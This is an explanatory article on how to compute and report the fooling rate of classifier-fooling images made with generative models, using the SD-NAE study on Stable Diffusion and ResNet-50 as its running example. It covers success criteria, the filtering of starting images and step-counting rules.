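# Measuring how often generated images fool a classifier: starting images, success rules and checks of the true class

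## What the fooling rate of generated images counts

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one class from a fixed list. Many of the classifiers used in this literature were trained on ImageNet, a photo collection whose usual list has 1,000 classes. An adversarial example is a picture that a particular classifier misclassifies but people recognize easily. For some years after researchers described the phenomenon in 2013, they mostly made adversarial examples by very slightly changing the pixels of a photograph. With a generative model, an experimenter can instead generate a picture of a jellyfish and adjust the model's inputs until the classifier returns "broom" even though the picture still shows a jellyfish.

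The fooling rate, also called the attack success rate, is the share of attempts to fool a classifier that succeed. One attempt with a generative model produces a series of images, and no dataset supplies their true classes, so the evaluator has to define success before calculating the rate. The running example here is *SD-NAE* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which steered the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to fool ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and reported a fooling rate of 43.5% over 200 attempts.

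F is the classifier under test, and F(x) is the class it gives to image x. The oracle, O, decides the true class; in practice, it is people or an automatic stand-in for them. O(x) can also be "none" when the image shows nothing on the list of classes. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, give their oracle a "garbage class" for such cases. The intended class, y, is the class the experimenter asked the generator to draw. The generator, G, is class-conditional: it takes a random vector z and a class y and returns an image, x = G(z, y). A new z gives a different image, ideally of the same class, but the construction does not guarantee that O(G(z, y)) = y.

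### Adversarial examples with and without an original

The two formal definitions that matter most here come from Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*. Let D be the set of images for which the oracle has an answer, T a set of test images within D, ε a small number and ‖·‖ a way of measuring the size of a pixel change. A perturbation-based adversarial example is any member of

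$$A_p=\{x\in D:\ \exists x'\in T,\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ F(x')=O(x')=O(x)\neq F(x)\}.$$

An unrestricted adversarial example is any member of

$$A_u=\{x\in D:\ O(x)\neq F(x)\}.$$

From left to right, the chain at the end of the upper formula means that the classifier was right about the original x′, the change did not alter the true class, and the classifier is wrong about the result. The lower formula keeps only the final inequality, so every member of A_p is also in A_u. Neither formula includes the intended class y.

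Evaluators rarely check the condition O(x′) = O(x), which requires the altered image to have the same true class as the original. The original comes from a labelled dataset, so its true class is known, and if the change is too small to notice, the altered image presumably still belongs to that class. Evaluators therefore reuse the original label, which lets them attack ten thousand photographs without asking anyone what is in them.

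Tramèr and colleagues write this inheritance down as an assumption and then break it. Working with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they turn a "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels, which is within the limit that attacks of that kind commonly allow. They also define the size of the smallest change that moves an image into another class:

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\|:\ O(x+\Delta)\notin\{O(x),\text{none}\}\}.$$

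A change smaller than ε*(x) cannot turn an image of one class into an image of another, though it might still make the image unrecognisable. But finding ε*(x) requires the oracle. A better measure of distance would not remove this need, because they prove that a distance which always puts images of the same class nearer than images of other classes is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Given such a distance, one could label any image by its nearest labelled neighbour. For the very small changes usual in attacks on photographs, it is probably still reasonable to assume that a generated image inherits the class of its starting image, but this remains an assumption.

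An image made from scratch has no starting image x′ from which to inherit a label. Song and colleagues therefore had people label their generated images. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest on telling birds from bicycles in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, and likewise concluded that human judges have to look at each picture once attackers may submit any picture they like. The evaluator does know what the generator was asked for. A request for a jellyfish is evidence that the picture shows one, and with a good generator it is strong evidence, but only for the image the generator makes before anyone starts optimising against a classifier.

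Papers use different terms and definitions, which affects which images count. Lin and colleagues call their pictures natural adversarial examples, which they define as misclassified images that arise in the real world and look realistic. They treat Stable Diffusion's output as a good approximation to that set. Collins, French and colleagues (2025), in *NatADiff*, use "natural" for a natural image that a classifier happens to get wrong, which is an ordinary test error. Their constrained examples, the counterpart of A_p, need not start from an image that the classifier got right, so every ordinary error qualifies with a perturbation of zero. Song's definition does not have this consequence. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, criticize discussions of unrestricted examples as imprecise and offer a tighter definition. It requires an original that the classifier got right and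 excludes images generated without one. SD-NAE is hard to place under this definition because each attempt starts from a picture that ResNet-50 classified correctly, but that picture is itself generated.

### How SD-NAE makes its images

A run is one optimisation from one starting image. It begins with a prompt such as "A high-quality image of cat". Stable Diffusion splits the prompt into tokens, which are roughly words, and looks up a vector for each one, called the token embedding. A text encoder combines these vectors into a single representation of the prompt. The image generator then takes a random latent z, which is essentially noise, and removes the noise over 20 rounds, guided by that representation, to produce the starting image.

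From here on, z and every word of the prompt except "cat" stay fixed. The program enlarges the image from 128 by 128 to 224 by 224 pixels, passes it to ResNet-50 and computes a loss. It traces the gradient of that loss back through the classifier, the generator and the text encoder to the vector for "cat", and moves the vector a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Then it generates a new image from the same noise and the altered vector. The image changes slightly, or sometimes substantially. Lin and colleagues take 20 gradient steps per run, and each one repeats all 20 rounds of noise removal. Below, "step" always means a gradient step.

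With e for the original vector of the class word and ê for the version under optimisation, the objective is

$$\min_{\hat e}\ \ L\big(F(G(z;\hat e)),\,y\big)+\lambda\,R(\hat e,e).$$

In the first term, F is the classifier's probabilities, not just its top answer. If any wrong answer will do, L is the negative cross-entropy for the intended class. This is the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to "cat", so minimising L lowers that probability. To get a specific wrong answer, the experimenter uses the ordinary cross-entropy with that wrong class in place of y.

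The other term is a penalty. R measures how far the vector has moved from where it began, for instance by cosine similarity, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Without some restraint, the optimisation can lower the probability of "cat" by turning the cat into a dog, which the classifier then correctly labels "dog". Lin and colleagues add that with few steps λ = 0 is often enough, since the vector cannot move far. A rough calculation supports their claim about the distance. Their optimiser, Adam, usually moves each coordinate by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so 20 steps at their rate of 0.001 would usually move each coordinate by at most about 0.02.

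A short distance between the word vectors may not keep the cat a cat. The objective does not include the oracle, and R compares two vectors without regard to what the picture shows. This is label inheritance again, applied to word vectors instead of pixels. I think it is less safe here, because a small change of pixels is visibly small, while a small change of the word vector can alter the background, pose, colours and angle of view all at once.

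Song and colleagues' earlier method uses a generative adversarial network, and its optimisation changes the random vector z while keeping the class input fixed. Their loss also includes a term that favours images that a separate classifier still assigns to the intended class, so part of the loss depends on the image itself. Lin and colleagues chose to alter the class word because this worked better in their trials than altering z or the encoding of the whole prompt. They suspect that the long noise-removal process weakens the gradient before it reaches z, and that changes to the whole encoding are partly wasted on tokens unrelated to the class.

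### The rate as a fraction

Suppose there are N runs, and run i has intended class y_i and produces the images x_{i,1}, …, x_{i,T}. The fooling rate is

$$\text{fooling rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i,$$

where S_i is 1 if run i succeeds and 0 if it does not. For SD-NAE, T is 20 and N is 200, so some 4,000 images shrink to 200 yes-or-no verdicts. Three choices fix the result: the denominator, the step rule and the label check.

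The denominator of the fooling rate is the number of runs the evaluator includes. Lin and colleagues include 200 runs, from ten classes with 20 latents each, and use only starting images that ResNet-50 classified correctly. The step rule determines which images can make a run a success. Under a last-step rule, only the final image, x_{i,T}, can. Lin and colleagues use an any-step rule, under which one qualifying image anywhere in the run is enough, so the rate cannot be lower than under a last-step rule on the same runs.

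The label check decides what makes a single image good. Label-only success asks just that F(x) differ from y. Strict success asks in addition that O(x) equal y. Loose success drops the intended class and asks that the image have some recognisable true class which F(x) misses; this is membership of Song's A_u. For a run that set out to draw broccoli, the possible cases look like this:

| People see | F answers | Label-only | Strict | Loose |
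|---|---|---|---|---|
| broccoli | cauliflower | yes | yes | yes |
| cauliflower | cauliflower | yes | no | no |
| cauliflower | cabbage | yes | no | yes |
| cauliflower | broccoli | no | no | yes |
| nothing on the list | cauliflower | yes | no | no |

The row in which people and classifier agree on cauliflower is the awkward one for label-only success, which credits the attack for a correct answer. SD-NAE uses the strict check. Written out in full, its rate is

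$$\frac{1}{200}\sum_{i=1}^{200}\mathbf 1\big[\,\exists\,t\le 20:\ O(x_{i,t})=y_i\neq F(x_{i,t})\,\big].$$

### Two meanings of "fooling rate"

Other papers put other things under the same name. The oldest usage seems to be that of Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, who looked for a single pixel pattern v that would upset a classifier when added to almost any photograph. Their "fooling rate", at first in quotation marks, is

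$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1\big[F(x_i+v)\neq F(x_i)\big],$$

the share of m images on which the prediction changes. The true class does not come into it, and one could compute the figure on photographs that nobody has labelled. This meaning has lasted. The glossary of the survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) has it, and so does *BackWeak* (2025), a paper on hidden triggers in classifiers.

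Elsewhere, the fooling rate is the share of correct predictions that an attack turns wrong. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks on radar image recognition, cites Moosavi-Dezfooli for the name but calculates the rate only over images that the classifier gets right without the attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of attacks through the audio track of models that also take video and text, applies the same restriction to its "attack success rate", so that errors the model would have made anyway do not inflate the figure.

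The fooling rate depends on which changes are counted. In an invented example, a classifier labels 80 of 100 photographs correctly. An attack makes 40 of those 80 answers wrong. It also changes 16 of the 20 answers that were already wrong, six of them to the correct class. If every changed answer counts as fooling, the rate is 56 out of 100, or 56%, including the six corrections. If only correct answers that become wrong count, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

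The two figures agree if the classifier labels every original correctly. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, count any change of label as fooling, but they test on 10,000 correctly classified images, so this applies to their results. SD-NAE's starting images are all correctly classified too. But neither formula is safe to use on generated images, because both assume that the true class stays the same. Applied to an SD-NAE run without modification, both reduce to label-only success.

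Mopuri and colleagues also object that the rate treats all mistakes alike, which is true of every version of it. Mistaking a mixing bowl for eggnog, which tends to come in a bowl, counts the same as mistaking it for a viaduct. One of their remedies counts a changed label only if the two classes are far enough apart in meaning.

### Valid, label-preserving, realistic, imperceptible

Papers on generated test images use several terms for an image that is "still good", and these are easy to confuse. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an image valid if a person can confidently give it some label from the task. Its label is preserved if that label is also the intended one. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, illustrate the difference with images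 that a digit classifier gets wrong. One is invalid because it is not a handwritten digit. Another is valid because it is clearly a digit, but its label is not preserved because it is not the digit expected.

Realism is separate from validity. Riccio and Tonella give the example of a digitally altered dog, which is valid because anyone would recognise it as an animal, though nobody would take it for a photograph. A sharp photograph of a car is realistic but is not a valid input for a classifier of animals.

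Imperceptibility is about whether a viewer can tell that an image has been altered. If someone repaints a wall in the background of a photograph in another plausible colour, a viewer who has never seen the original will suspect nothing, even though many pixels have changed by a large amount. Fazlija and colleagues test for imperceptibility by asking people to rate how modified each picture looks, and they require the average rating of the altered images to be within a tolerance Δ of the average for the originals. They deliberately separate this from photorealism. Many ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an altered image with the same flaws passes, however poor it looks. Images made from scratch have no originals, so the test needs a substitute. The generator's own unoptimised output is an obvious candidate, but a picture could then pass by looking exactly as artificial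 as the rest of that output.

Strict success, O(x) = y ≠ F(x), covers validity and label preservation but not the other two. The person acting as the oracle can still bring realism into the judgment. Lin and colleagues write that a run counts as long as it yields at least one "natural-looking" adversarial example, which is more than their formula requires. Song and colleagues build realism into the definition by describing the oracle's domain as the images that look realistic to humans. Read literally, their definition would exclude the altered dog, which Riccio and Tonella's definition admits.

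## Choosing the classes and the starting images

Before the first run, the evaluator decides which classes to ask for and which starting images to accept. These decisions determine the denominator of the fooling rate. If the evaluator accepts starting images that the classifier already gets wrong, even an attack that does nothing can have a high fooling rate.

### How SD-NAE arrived at its 200 starts

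Lin and colleagues began with 100 random ImageNet classes. For each class they generated 100 images from random latents, without any optimisation, and measured how often ResNet-50 gave the class named in the prompt. They dropped every class with an accuracy below 90%, which left 25. They would later judge the images themselves, so from those 25 they picked by hand ten classes whose meaning was clear to them. The ten were broccoli, candle, forklift, fountain, gorilla, hamster, jellyfish, lion, microphone and strawberry. For each class they prepared 20 latents whose starting image ResNet-50 classified correctly.

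The starting images had to be classified correctly so that any success could be credited to the method. If ResNet-50 already misclassifies the starting image of a lion, the run has an adversarial example before optimisation begins. If the starting image is classified correctly, a later error must come from the change to the word vector, since the noise and the rest of the prompt stay the same. Lin and colleagues applied the same rule when they tested a rival method on a generative adversarial network.

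Most of the selection happened at the level of classes. A class failed the threshold only if ResNet-50 disagreed with the prompt on at least 11 of its 100 images. Since 75 classes failed, ResNet-50 disagreed with the prompt on at least 825 of the 10,000 images. In the classes that passed, it disagreed on at most 10% of the images. At 90% accuracy, collecting 20 correctly classified starting images takes about 22 attempts, so the last filter probably removed no more than two or three images per class.

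The 90% threshold also separates classes imprecisely. If ResNet-50's true accuracy on a class is 88%, it still has about a one-in-three chance of getting 90 or more right in a sample of 100 images. Accuracy here means agreement with the prompt, and the generator was a small version of Stable Diffusion. Some of the disagreements may therefore be images in which the generator failed to draw the class and ResNet-50 correctly classified what it drew instead.

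### What happens without the filter

Let *a* be the share of starting images that the classifier gets right, and *s* the share of runs from correct starts that succeed. Suppose that the evaluator skips the filter and lets the starting image itself, at step 0, count as a success. Every wrong start succeeds immediately, and a share *s* of the others succeeds later. The unfiltered rate is

$$U=(1-a)+a\,s.$$

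SD-NAE's own figure for *s* is 0.435. With a start accuracy of 0.90,

$$U=0.10+0.90\times0.435=0.4915,$$

or about 49.2%. With a start accuracy of 0.50, it is 0.50 + 0.2175, or about 71.8%. Both calculations hold *s* fixed, so the method is no better in one case than in the other. In fact, the part of the rate that comes from the optimisation, *a·s*, falls from 39.2% to 21.8% while the total rises. A method that never changes the image has *s* = 0 and would still score 10% in one case and 50% in the other.

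The inflation is U − s = (1 − a)(1 − s), so it is largest when the attack is weak and the classifier is inaccurate. For SD-NAE's ten classes it would have been modest, because the class threshold had already kept *a* at about 0.90 or higher. If *s* stayed the same, skipping the last filter could have raised the reported rate to roughly 49% at most.

However, there is no good reason to expect *s* to stay the same for other classes. *Embedding Hidden Adversarial Capabilities in Pre-Trained Diffusion Models* (Beerens and Higham, 2025) gives figures that allow a check. Beerens and Higham altered the weights of Stable Diffusion 2 so that its pictures of one chosen class would fool the classifier Inception-v3, and did this separately for each of ten ImageNet classes. They also generated 100 pictures of each class with the unaltered model, from the same random noise. The two columns on the left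 are their measurements, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Class | Correct without attack | Correct after attack | Wrong after attack | Correct starts made wrong (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French horn | 100% | 98% | 2% | 2% |
| English springer | 98% | 28% | 72% | 71% |
| golf ball | 97% | 81% | 19% | 16% |
| chain saw | 94% | 87% | 13% | 7% |
| church | 94% | 83% | 17% | 12% |
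| tench | 90% | 3% | 97% | 97% |
| garbage truck | 87% | 75% | 25% | 14% |
| parachute | 69% | 63% | 37% | 9% |
| gas pump | 62% | 40% | 60% | 35% |
| cassette player | 42% | 26% | 74% | 38% |

After the attack, Inception-v3 misclassified 74% of the cassette players and 72% of the English springers, but it had already misclassified 58 of the 100 cassette players before the attack. Among images it had initially classified correctly, the attack succeeded nearly twice as often on springers as on cassette players. Over all ten classes, Inception-v3 misclassified 16.7% of the untouched images and 41.6% of the attacked ones, and the attack caused errors on at least 29.9% of the images it had initially classified correctly.

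A class's accuracy on the starting images is a poor predictor of how well the attack works. Accuracy on the tench, a fish, started at 90% and fell sharply, while accuracy on the parachute started at 69% and barely changed. The 71.8% above is therefore an example of the arithmetic, not a forecast of what SD-NAE would score on harder classes.

### Rates over all images and rates over correct starts

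The last two columns of the table have different denominators, and published success rates use both. Suppose an attack leaves a share *r* of all images wrong. If it never corrects an error that was there before, then

$$s=\frac{r-(1-a)}{a}.$$

If it does correct some, the true *s* is higher, because more of the correct starts must have gone wrong to produce the same total, which is why the table has "at least". An evaluator who has both images from each start can avoid the assumption by counting the changes directly.

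*Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) defines the attack success rate as the percentage of all 1,000 test images that the classifier misclassifies. Its results table includes a row for the untouched photographs, of which ResNet-50 misclassifies 7.0%. ADef, an older attack in the same table that slightly deforms the picture, has a success rate of 9.0% on ResNet-50 when the attacker prepares the images on a different classifier. By the formula, ADef fooled ResNet-50 on only about 2% of the photographs that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, assuming that ResNet-50 still misclassified all the others after the attack. The adjustment matters much less for a strong attack.

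*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of around 72% in a small test of its own, and a classifier accuracy of around 20% after the attack. These figures are consistent if the 72% is a share of the images classified correctly before the attack, but not if it is a share of all images, which would leave an accuracy of 28%. If *a* is the starting accuracy and *s* is the success rate, the accuracy after the attack is *a*(1 − *s*), again assuming no corrections. This gives a starting accuracy of about 71%.

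Accuracy after the attack measures how well the classifier performs under attack. To work out how much of the error the attack caused, a reader also needs the accuracy on the same kind of image before the attack.

### The start needs two checks

So far, "correct" has meant only that the classifier gives the intended class, F(x) = y. A starting image must also show that class, O(x) = y.

Suppose a run is meant to draw broccoli, but the starting image shows cauliflower and the classifier labels it "broccoli". The image passes the check on F, yet it already counts as a success under the loose criterion. Under the label-only criterion, the run succeeds if the classifier's output later changes to the correct label. Under the strict criterion, the run will probably fail, because the optimisation would have to turn the picture into broccoli. A bad starting image can therefore raise or lower the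 fooling rate, depending on the success rule.

The reverse case is a picture of cauliflower that the classifier labels "cauliflower". It fails the check on F, and an evaluator who looks no further will record a classifier error when in fact the generator drew the wrong thing. This also affects the unfiltered rate, because the term 1 − *a* counts every disagreement with the prompt as a success, while the strict criterion counts only images with O(x) = y ≠ F(x). If 10% of starts fail the check on F and 40% of those failures are pictures of something else, the rate in the first example is 0.06 + 0.3915, or about 45.2%, provided that none of the misdrawn pictures succeeds later.

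*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions of an adversarial example x′ made from a starting image x, where F is the classifier's answer and O is the true class. In the first, the classifier changes its answer, F(x′) ≠ F(x). In the second, the error-region definition, it is wrong about the altered image, F(x′) ≠ O(x′). In the third, its new answer differs from the true class of the starting image, F(x′) ≠ O(x). All three agree if the classifier was right about the starting image and the alteration preserved the true class. Checking both F(x) and O(x) against the prompted class establishes that the classifier was right and that the starting image matches the prompt. People still have to look at the altered image to check that its true class hasn't changed.

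Probably few starting images of broccoli fail the check on O. Lin and colleagues looked at 100 untouched pictures of broccoli and found that eight looked weird and unnatural. They don't say how many of the eight ResNet-50 still classified correctly. If these were the 100 pictures from the class selection, at most ten were misclassified. Those could include all eight odd-looking pictures, leaving none among the correct starts. If ResNet-50 instead classified all eight correctly, a random set of 20 correct starts would contain one or two of them. Some of the odd-looking pictures may still show broccoli, so the number with O(x) ≠ y could be even lower.

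The mismatch between what a classifier detects and what people see can be large if the prompt is unusual. Sato, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models*, wrote prompts that removed the features by which people recognise an object. Neural networks still detected the object in 88% of cases, while 93% of the human subjects did not notice it. Because these prompts were designed to produce the mismatch, the figures don't measure how common it is with an ordinary request for broccoli. They show that checking whether a classifier agrees with the prompt can't replace looking at the picture.

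Checking images by eye takes little time at this stage. SD-NAE had 200 starting images, compared with about 4,000 from the optimisation, and a person could have checked the 200 in well under an hour. Lin and colleagues mention only ResNet-50's prediction when they describe how they filtered the starting images.

### The case against filtering

The filter arguably makes the test easy to interpret by making it unrepresentative. SD-NAE's result covers ten classes that the generator draws well, ResNet-50 recognises well and people find unambiguous. Three quarters of the random classes failed the accuracy threshold. The same threshold would remove garbage trucks, parachutes, gas pumps and cassette players from Beerens and Higham's classes.

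This could make SD-NAE's 43.5% too high or too low for a typical ImageNet class. A class with many natural errors may have many starting images that the classifier only just gets right, and these should be easier to turn into errors. Beerens and Higham's results weakly support this. When they altered the generator against one of the other nine classes, accuracy on French horns stayed at 100% every time, while accuracy on cassette players ranged from 29% to 42%. But if accuracy is low because the generator draws the class badly, more runs will fail the check on O, which will lower the strict rate.

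A second objection is that the filter discards the errors a tester is looking for. If ResNet-50 misclassifies an untouched picture of a lion, nobody had to engineer that error. Collins and colleagues regard ordinary errors on natural images as the strongest kind of unrestricted adversarial example. There is no perturbation for a defence to remove, and several classifiers often make the same mistake, perhaps because they have learned the same shortcuts. In their example, a model that relies on the sea to recognise sharks may fail on a shark lying on sand. A misclassified starting image can expose the same kind of shortcut, even though it is generated rather than natural.

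Finding such errors can also take little computation. In a class at the 90% threshold, the classifier disagrees with the prompt on two of every 20 untouched images on average. A run of SD-NAE also generates about 20 images, but it computes gradients through the generator at each step, takes about a minute, and succeeds less than half the time. Some of the disagreements will be due to bad drawings, and disagreements would be rare in a class with 99% accuracy. But a tester who only wants a collection of misclassified pictures should at least look at the untouched ones before optimising anything.

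These objections are right about what the filtered rate leaves out, but they don't show that starting images the classifier already gets wrong should count as successes of the attack. The appropriate count depends on the evaluator's purpose. Crediting a method requires starting images that the classifier got right, because otherwise two methods' success rates could differ only because one generator produces confusing pictures more often. If the evaluator instead wants to find the classifier's faults, every recognisable picture it gets wrong should count, whatever produced it.

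Theoretical work often takes the second view. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define adversarial risk as the probability that an input has an adversarial example within a given distance. Under the error-region definition, an input that the classifier already gets wrong is its own adversarial example, at distance zero. The risk therefore has the same form as the unfiltered rate, (1 − *a*) + *a·s*, where *s* is now the share of correctly classified inputs with an adversarial example within that distance. This makes sense as a measure of the classifier and its inputs, but it would be a strange way to score an attack because it includes errors that the attack didn't cause.

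Unlike sampling, the optimisation also gives the tester a pair of images from the same noise, one classified correctly and one not. If the two differ only a little, the difference is a clue to what misled the classifier. The pair becomes less useful as the difference grows. Collins and colleagues' method produces pictures that differ visibly from those generated without it, so a correctly classified starting image is less informative about the finished picture.

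The remedy is to report the unfiltered error rate beside the filtered fooling rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 940 of 1,000 untouched images showed the intended class, the classifier got 50 of those 940 wrong, and 87 of 200 runs from correct starts succeeded. The report would then give an error rate of 5.3% and a fooling rate of 43.5%. It should also give the number of classes dropped at each stage and the reason. Most of this takes no extra work. Lin and colleagues had already measured ResNet-50's accuracy on 10,000 untouched images when choosing their classes, and a list of the 100 class accuracies would have shown readers how unusual the final ten were. They would still have needed people to check a sample of the images where the classifier disagreed with the intended class, to separate the classifier's errors from the generator's.

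### Attacks that start from a real photograph

Some attacks use a generative model but start from a photograph. They first reconstruct the photograph with the generator and then alter the reconstruction. The reconstruction is therefore the starting image to filter on, even though the photograph has a known label.

The method of Chen and colleagues runs Stable Diffusion's denoising process backwards to find noise from which the model would regenerate a photograph, guided by a caption that another model writes. Each backward step introduces a slight error, and the guidance from the caption amplifies it, so the regenerated image can differ from the photograph. To reduce this difference, the method tunes an additional input at each step. It then changes the noise to fool a classifier.

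R(x) denotes the reconstruction of photograph x with no adversarial change. If F(x) = y but F(R(x)) ≠ y, the reconstruction alone has fooled the classifier, but the error is counted as a success for the attack. The starting image must therefore satisfy F(R(x)) = y and O(R(x)) = y. Checking that F(x) = y is not enough, and it is not needed to attribute a later error to the attack.

Chen and colleagues measured this baseline. Averaged over ten classifiers, the error rate was 6.83% on the photographs and 7.36% on the unattacked reconstructions. Averaged over eleven defences and specially trained models, it was 6.77% and 7.40%. For ResNet-50, reconstruction raised the error rate from 7.0% to 8.0%, but the attack raised it to 60.6%, even though the attacker had prepared the images on another classifier. Of the reconstructions that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, at least 57.2% became errors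 after the attack.

The difference of one percentage point is a net figure, however. On 1,000 photographs, it means 10 more errors, which could be 10 new errors and no corrections, or 40 new errors and 30 corrections. Reconstruction can correct errors, since EfficientNet-b7's error rate was 8.7% on the photographs and 8.3% on the reconstructions. For ResNet-50, the two averages only show that between 10 and 80 of the 930 correctly classified photographs had misclassified reconstructions, or between 1.1% and 8.6%. An evaluator who filters only on the photographs would start with that share of false successes, which filtering on the reconstructions would remove.

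Other ways of rebuilding a photograph reduce accuracy far more. Räber and colleagues studied a defence that compresses and restores each picture before it reaches the classifier. Without an attack, ResNet-50's accuracy on the restored pictures ranged from 46.0% to 78.7%, depending on the compression model. Part of this spread comes from the ResNet-50 weights, which were not the same in every experiment. The comparison is cleaner within one compression model, CRDR, which has a setting for how realistic the restored picture should look. ResNet-50's accuracy was 46.0% at the low setting and 61.7% at the high one. Räber and colleagues also list accuracies of 75.5% and 66.2%, again without an attack, for two defences that clean pictures with a diffusion model.

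These systems are defences, and an attack's reconstruction step is unlikely to be as lossy as heavy compression. But the loss ranges from half a percentage point to tens of points, so the evaluator has to measure it for the particular pipeline. The evaluator can do this by running the complete attack with its adversarial change set to zero and classifying the output.

Evaluators still don't always report how much accuracy is lost to reconstruction alone. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, also reconstruct photographs with Stable Diffusion, and they report the classifier's accuracy over the whole set of 1,000. On four classifiers trained to resist attacks, the average accuracy is 83.2% on the original photographs and 15.5% after one version of their attack. That fall of 67.7 points includes any loss from the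 reconstruction. If the loss is as small as in the 2023 study, it hardly matters here, but it could matter for the weaker variants they test.

Their experiments also included, for comparison, an attack that searches for images right on the classifier's decision boundary. Many of its images returned to their original class once saved as ordinary 8-bit files. The attack looked weaker when it was allowed more queries. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9% with 360 queries per image to 45.2% with 7,200, as the images moved closer to the originals. A starting image near the boundary can change class in the same way. The evaluator should save the image, load it again and resize it as the classifier requires before checking F, and people should judge that same file.

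### Pipelines whose output varies at random

The start filter relies on the pipeline producing the same image again if the attack changes nothing. This holds in SD-NAE because the sampling method adds no noise of its own and the latent stays fixed. Beerens and Higham get the same effect by giving the original and altered generators the same random seeds.

Other pipelines draw new random numbers while they run. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) describes an attack that adds fresh noise at each denoising step, along with a push towards a chosen wrong class. The attack generates a complete image, adjusts the initial noise, and repeats this a set number of times, keeping an image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class. Even with both adversarial adjustments switched off, every repetition would give a different image. A success may therefore be due to chance, and more repetitions make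 a chance success more likely.

Checking one draw per starting point does not solve this. Suppose that half of the starting points always give a correctly classified image and the other half do so 80% of the time, so that the accuracy of a single draw is 90%. Among the starting points that pass the check, those from the unreliable half make up 0.40/0.90, or 44%, and each has a 20% chance of an error on the next draw. Without any attack, 8.9% of the starting points that passed would therefore fail on that draw, almost as many as the 10% that would fail without the check.

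It is better to fix the random numbers, so that the attacked and unattacked images differ only in the attack. If this is impossible, the evaluator can run the unattacked pipeline on the same starting points, with the same number of repetitions and the same rule for keeping an image, and report how often it succeeds. This baseline replaces the condition F(x) = y for a single starting image.

The baseline has to match the goal of the attack. Huang and Tang's attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong answer, which rarely happens by chance. If the classifier misclassifies 10% of unattacked images and the evaluator picks the target at random from the other 999 ImageNet classes, the classifier assigns an unattacked image to the target class 0.01% of the time on average. The chance is much higher if the classifier often confuses the target with the intended class, as it might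 with cauliflower and broccoli. If any wrong answer counts as a success, the baseline is the full 10%.

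## Deciding which step of a run may count

The classifier may classify some images in a run correctly and others incorrectly, and the step rule reduces these results to a single yes or no for the run.

### Three rules

There are three obvious ways to do it.

- Last-step rule: take all T steps, look only at the image from step T, and count the run if that image meets the success criterion.
- Any-step rule: take all T steps, look at every image, and count the run if at least one meets the criterion.
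- First-misclassification rule: stop as soon as the classifier's answer differs from the intended class, look at that image, and count the run if it meets the criterion. A run that reaches step T without a misclassification fails.

Let g_{i,t} be 1 if image x_{i,t} meets the success criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and let τ_i be the first step at which F(x_{i,t}) ≠ y_i. Then

$$S_i^{\text{last}}=g_{i,T},\qquad S_i^{\text{any}}=\max_{t\le T}g_{i,t},\qquad S_i^{\text{first}}=g_{i,\tau_i},$$

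with the last of these set to 0 if no τ_i exists.

The last-step rule measures how often the optimisation ends on a good adversarial image, which matters to someone who will use whatever the program returns. The any-step rule measures how often a search of T steps finds at least one such image. The first-misclassification rule measures how often the classifier's first error is a genuine one, which matters in an automatic pipeline that halts at the first error and passes on only that image.

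Some invented runs for broccoli, scored with the strict check, show how the rules differ:

| What happens in the run | Last step | Any step | First misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear broccoli, misclassified from step 9 to the end | yes | yes | yes |
| Clear broccoli, misclassified at steps 9 to 12 only | no | yes | yes |
| Misclassified mush at step 6, then misclassified broccoli from step 9 to the end | yes | yes | no |
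| Misclassified mush at step 6, misclassified broccoli at step 9 only | no | yes | no |
| Mush whenever the classifier is wrong | no | no | no |

The any-step rate is always at least as high as the last-step and first-misclassification rates, and either of those two can be higher than the other. Under the label-only check, stopping at the first misclassification gives exactly the any-step rate, because both rules count a run as a success if the classifier mislabels an image at any step. The two rates can differ only when a person also checks the image.

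Dou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *You Only Look One Step*, measure success after the optimisation has finished, which amounts to a last-step rule. They generated 1,300 images of 13 ImageNet classes with a diffusion model, dropped the 121 that a ResNet-50 already got wrong, and altered the initial noise of the rest over 30 steps. With their new way of computing gradients, 96.32% ended up misclassified, compared with 52.54% and 51.61% for two older ways. Counting a misclassification at any step could add at most 3.7 points to the new method's rate, but up to about 48 points to the others. If the older methods often produced a misclassified image that later steps turned back into a correctly classified one, part of the gap comes from the step rule, but the published rates aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

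### The case for counting any step

An attacker needs only one image that works and can save it as soon as it appears. A tester looking for a classifier's faults can do the same. Later optimisation steps don't change the saved image, so it still fools the classifier.

Attack software has often discarded such images. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) use the term "silent success" for an attack whose final point is not adversarial although an earlier point on its path was. They found that in four widely used software libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks), the standard attack, which changes the pixels a little at each step within a fixed limit, returned its last point even if that point had failed.

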